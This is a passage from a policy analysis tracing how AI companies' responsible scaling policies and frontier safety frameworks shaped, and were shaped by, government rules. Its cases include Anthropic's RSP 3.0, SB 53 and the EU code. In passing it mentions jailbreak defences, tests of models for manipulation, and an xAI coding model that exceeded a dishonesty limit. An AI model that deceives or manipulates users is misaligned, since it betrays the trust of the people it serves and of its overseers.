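| Pausing or delaying training after worrying results | May 2023 paper | California's outline bill and the British request, September 2023 |
| Outside audits | May 2023 paper | European Parliament's text, June 2023, which required independent experts |
| Telling regulators about worrying results | May 2023 paper | White House commitments, July 2023 |
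| Stronger security for more dangerous models | May 2023 paper; Anthropic's graded version, September 2023 | US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, July 2024 |
| Safeguards set in advance for each level of danger | METR and Anthropic, September 2023 | British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, October 2023 |
| Specific limits on staff access to model weights | White House commitments, July 2023 | The same text |

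Only the limits on staff access appeared first in a government text, and the companies may have helped to write it.

The paper also explains choices that the White House list of July 2023 cannot. OpenAI made persuasion one of its four risk categories, and the paper had listed persuasion while the White House had not. The paper also listed cyberattacks, weapons, self-proliferation and AI development, which between them cover OpenAI's other three categories. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which was on the paper's list too. The paper listed deception as well, five months before President Biden's executive order referred to it.

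Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks partly by damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars", the scale that Anthropic and OpenAI later used. The phrase is not distinctive enough to prove copying, but staff from both companies co-wrote the paper, so the companies probably did not arrive at it independently.

The paper weakens one piece of evidence for the EU code's influence. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework soon after the code was finished, but it already had a project testing models for manipulation by May 2023. One test was a game in which the model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The code may therefore have led the company to turn an existing research subject into a risk category.

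The features in the May 2023 paper predate the White House commitments, the British request and every version of SB 1047. Shevlane and colleagues had discussed the paper's subject at two events in February 2023, before the European Parliament voted on duties for foundation models. The EU's draft Act already existed, but they write that the Act's focus on particular uses leaves a gap, because a sufficiently dangerous model could pose a risk even in a seemingly harmless use.

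The design therefore came before any rule that contained it, but the people who proposed it were already thinking about regulation. They recommended that policymakers require outside audits and write tests for extreme risks into the rules for releasing models. They also suggested that developers might one day need a regulator's approval for a risky training run.

### What the designers wanted from lawmakers

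Karnofsky published his account of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its own RSP, which he was defending. He knows the history well but has a stake in how people judge it. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0.

He recalls three goals. The first was to create a "forcing function" for safety work. If a company has publicly said that it needs certain protections before it can safely build a more capable model, it will work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to provide a testbed for practices that regulation could later adopt. The third was to build agreement about the risks and the protections against them, partly by getting companies to connect test results to specific threats.

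Karnofsky hoped that if governments came to want strong action, they would treat company practice as a minimum and demand more. If they did not, voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get. This hope is nearly the opposite of wanting to forestall regulation, though a company could still use the same policy for that purpose, whatever its designers wanted.

Karnofsky thinks the forcing function worked best for defending against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to them, for certain dangerous uses, without something very like its policy. The work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He is less sure about security, where the policy led to more investment but may have drawn attention away from dull, general improvements. He also sees some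 progress towards agreement about risks, including more published risk assessments.

The regulatory goal had mixed results. Having such a policy is now a substantial part of what the most promising laws require. But according to Karnofsky, no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious protections, or a pause in set circumstances. He explains that, in the current political climate, laws can much more easily require what AI developers already do than what none of them does. The policymakers involved care a great deal about not slowing the industry.

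CSIS found the same pattern in its comparison of American state bills up to June 2026. The strictest proposals failed, and the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Europe fits this pattern less well, since the EU's code requires more reporting and outside evaluation than companies had volunteered. Where Karnofsky's observation holds, researchers who want a law to require a practice must first get a company to adopt it, and companies can limit what a future law will contain by limiting what they do now.

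Karnofsky wrote two and a half years after the events, but METR's 2023 post supports his account of the testbed by describing it in similar terms. His claim that a voluntary pause was never a core goal is harder to accept without qualification, because METR had made readiness to pause one of its five components and even discussed an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities. But he means only that the policies were never mainly intended to bring about a substantial pause without regulation, and METR's post had an escape clause for developers whose competitors raced ahead.

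Christiano gave more weight to the possibility of a pause. In his October 2023 essay on responsible scaling policies and regulation, he argued that Anthropic's policy already reduced risk because it made protective work more urgent, and made a pause more likely if that work was late. He thought very good policies, implemented well, might cut the risk by a factor of about ten, but this would still leave too much risk. He did not expect every developer to adopt such policies or outsiders to supervise them adequately.

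He supported voluntary policies partly because he expected them to make good regulation more likely. He thought they would give lawmakers information about what was feasible, help companies and officials develop the necessary procedures, and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He acknowledged that he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on conversations with people who knew more.

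Christiano's case therefore depended partly on the policies helping to produce law, but he also expected some benefit from voluntary adoption alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht were more skeptical in July 2024. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports their argument that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Frontier developers need billions of dollars from investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate commitments that threaten their returns. On this argument, even a sincere company needs a law that also binds its competitors.

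Expected regulation could also have influenced how much the first policies promised. Karnofsky notes that he and his colleagues introduced them when prospects for strong regulation seemed roughly at their peak. He doubted that a company could protect its model weights from the most capable states within a few years, but thought it worth agreeing on the goal and working towards it. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic similarly recalls that it expected some protections for the most capable models to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped governments would see the dangers by the time such models arrived and would help.

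This is evidence of an influence that comparing dates or wording would miss. No bill specified what Anthropic should write about its highest safety levels, but the company found it easier to make demanding promises for a future in which it expected governments to act. The evidence is only moderately strong because both accounts are recollections that also help explain why Anthropic withdrew the promises.

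### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Strong protection of model weights against states, for example, is now only a recommendation.

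Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the least careful would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly accelerate AI research or similarly sensitive work, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic considers likely, a close race against developers with weaker protections.

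*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the 2026 condition about competitors to a footnote in the 2023 policy. The footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, but many readers took it to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

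Anthropic broadened the exception about two weeks after the veto of SB 1047, and dropped the promise when federal regulation looked unlikely. One would expect this sequence if the prospect of law had been supporting the commitment. But competition was also growing, and Anthropic's models were approaching the levels at which the promise would have become burdensome.

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much politics mattered. The company's announcement gives an anti-regulatory political climate as one of three reasons for the change, along with ambiguous test results and requirements that are very hard for one company to meet alone. Karnofsky denies that a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted the change, and says he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a damaging pause. He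 felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

One of the original designers led the effort to remove the pause commitment, because he had come to think that a pause by one company would usually do little good. This fits poorly with a simple version of the advocacy explanation. If safety advocates alone had kept the commitment in place, it should have survived while they kept their influence.

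In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The RSP remains Anthropic's voluntary account of best practice. Comparing the two gives some idea of what law alone produces.

| Subject | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated research |
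| Levels of danger | Tiers for each risk | Capability thresholds |
| Protections | Described, but not binding for each tier, according to Gallagher | At least the existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, with further plans for automated research |
| Delaying a model | No binding requirement attached to the tiers | Only in the scenarios involving competitors |
| Public reporting of risk | Framework published | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
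| Enforcement | Fines under SB 53 of up to $1 million per violation | Annual outside review of procedures, and reputation |

The legal document covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary RSP. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. The law kept cyber risk in writing after the RSP dropped it. Two months after version 3.0, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability.

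The voluntary document commits Anthropic to more. Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and argues that Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. A company facing fines has a reason to promise little in the document that a regulator will enforce. A less cynical explanation is that Anthropic wanted to keep the RSP focused on the worst risks, without adding every legal obligation to it.

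In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning the transparency practices it made mandatory. The law could not protect the pause commitment in this way because that commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and Anthropic openly dropped it two months later.

Two documents from one company are a limited test, and both regulation and safety advocacy influenced each document. SB 53 took its basic form from voluntary frameworks, so the tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework come partly from the work of researchers in 2023. A developer without a voluntary policy might also have put more into its compliance framework. Still, safety advocates have had some of their greatest influence at Anthropic, and the law alone did not get the company to put binding protections in its compliance framework.

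The voluntary policy has since had some effect without the threat of a pause. Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements for future models with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it was only moderately confident of success at the outset.

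On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RSP required the pause. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

The decision shows that a company can pause without having promised to in writing, but it covers only general release, whereas the old commitment also covered training. The decision may also have had a political purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary actions alongside principles that Amodei wants lawmakers to adopt. By then Anthropic had concluded in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough, and it was asking for much stronger rules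 than those it had supported in SB 53.

### Safety researchers, imitation and competition

If researchers drove the design, companies that employed them should have acted sooner than others under the same rules. The seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 allow a rough comparison. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped write the May 2023 paper, and those companies were the first three of the seven to publish a framework. No staff from Amazon, Inflection, Meta or Microsoft worked on the paper. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks much later, and Inflection did not publish one.

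This is fairly good evidence, because all seven had made the same promises and faced similar prospects of American and European law. But authorship is a crude measure of a company's safety work, and the first three companies were also among the leading developers of frontier models, so they had more reason than most to expect that their next model might be dangerous or that regulators would look at them first.

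A larger group of researchers did not guarantee a stronger framework. Google DeepMind had ten of the authors but published after Anthropic and OpenAI, left safeguards to be decided case by case, and scored slightly below Meta in SaferAI's ratings. Executives decide how much of the researchers' design becomes a commitment. Outsiders can also make up for a small internal group, as SaferAI did when it helped G42.

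Companies with more safety researchers have not always followed their frameworks either. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that Google at first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, and later said it had done additional evaluations but did not publish them.

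xAI's breach was plainer. A week after its August 2025 framework set the 50% limit on dishonesty, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

Imitation explains much of how the design spread. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top" and counts OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks among the results. Anthropic probably did influence them, but both companies had helped write the May 2023 paper and may have needed only an example or a push. Imitation is easier to see in the later frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and G42, which took terms or methods from the first three. By 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had a framework. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier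 AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the frameworks' shared components as in line with the Seoul commitments.

Government action and imitation together spread the design. Governments drew much of what they asked for from the earlier frameworks, and the Seoul deadline may have led more developers to adopt the design sooner.

Competition can also weaken commitments. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Time the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding its new reports. They still thought it was better to be honest about a promise than to keep one the company would not follow. Advocacy seems better at getting a company to adopt a demanding commitment than at getting it to keep that commitment once rivals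 decline to match it. Christiano wanted regulation to solve this problem.

### The cases compared

In the table, "strong" means a document, a deadline or distinctive wording is hard to explain any other way. "Moderate" means the influence is likely but there is a serious alternative explanation, and "weak" means little more than timing or a general resemblance supports it.

| Case | Direction of influence | Features affected | Strength of evidence |
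|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and advocacy, 2023 | Researchers to both companies and governments | Dangerous-capability tests, pausing, safeguards matched to capabilities | Strong |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Commitments to frameworks | Weight-security measures in Anthropic's policy | Strong, though companies may have helped to write the commitments |
| British request, 2023 | Request to frameworks | When OpenAI announced its framework; perhaps when Anthropic published | Moderate for OpenAI, weak for Anthropic |
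| US executive order, 2023 | Voluntary commitments to order | Subjects of the test results that developers had to report | Moderate; weak for any effect on frameworks |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024–25 | Mainly frameworks to guidance | Threat lists; perhaps promises to notify government | Strong for the threat lists, weak for the promises |
| EU AI Act and code, up to July 2025 | Frameworks to code | Required framework, risk tiers, no proceeding if risks are unacceptable | Strong |
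| EU code, after July 2025 | Code to company documents | Reporting, internal roles, compliance documents; perhaps manipulation as a risk | Strong for METR's template and xAI's wording, weak for manipulation |
| SB 1047, 2023–24 | Mainly frameworks to bill | Safety and security protocol; perhaps Anthropic's annual outside review | Strong for the protocol, weak for the review |
| SB 53, 2025–26 | Both directions | Published frameworks and capability thresholds in law; separate compliance documents at companies | Strong in both directions |
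| Compute thresholds in law | Little effect on frameworks | Which models legal compliance documents cover | Strong for those documents; no visible effect on the 2023–24 thresholds |
| Seoul commitments, 2024–25 | Frameworks to commitments, then commitments to new frameworks | General design, then publication dates and some of Meta's wording | Strong |
| Developers' dealings with lawmakers | Frameworks to proposed laws | Laws that require a framework but leave its details to companies | Moderate |
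| Imitation between companies | Early frameworks to later ones | Risk levels, threshold names, general structure | Strong for later frameworks, moderate for OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
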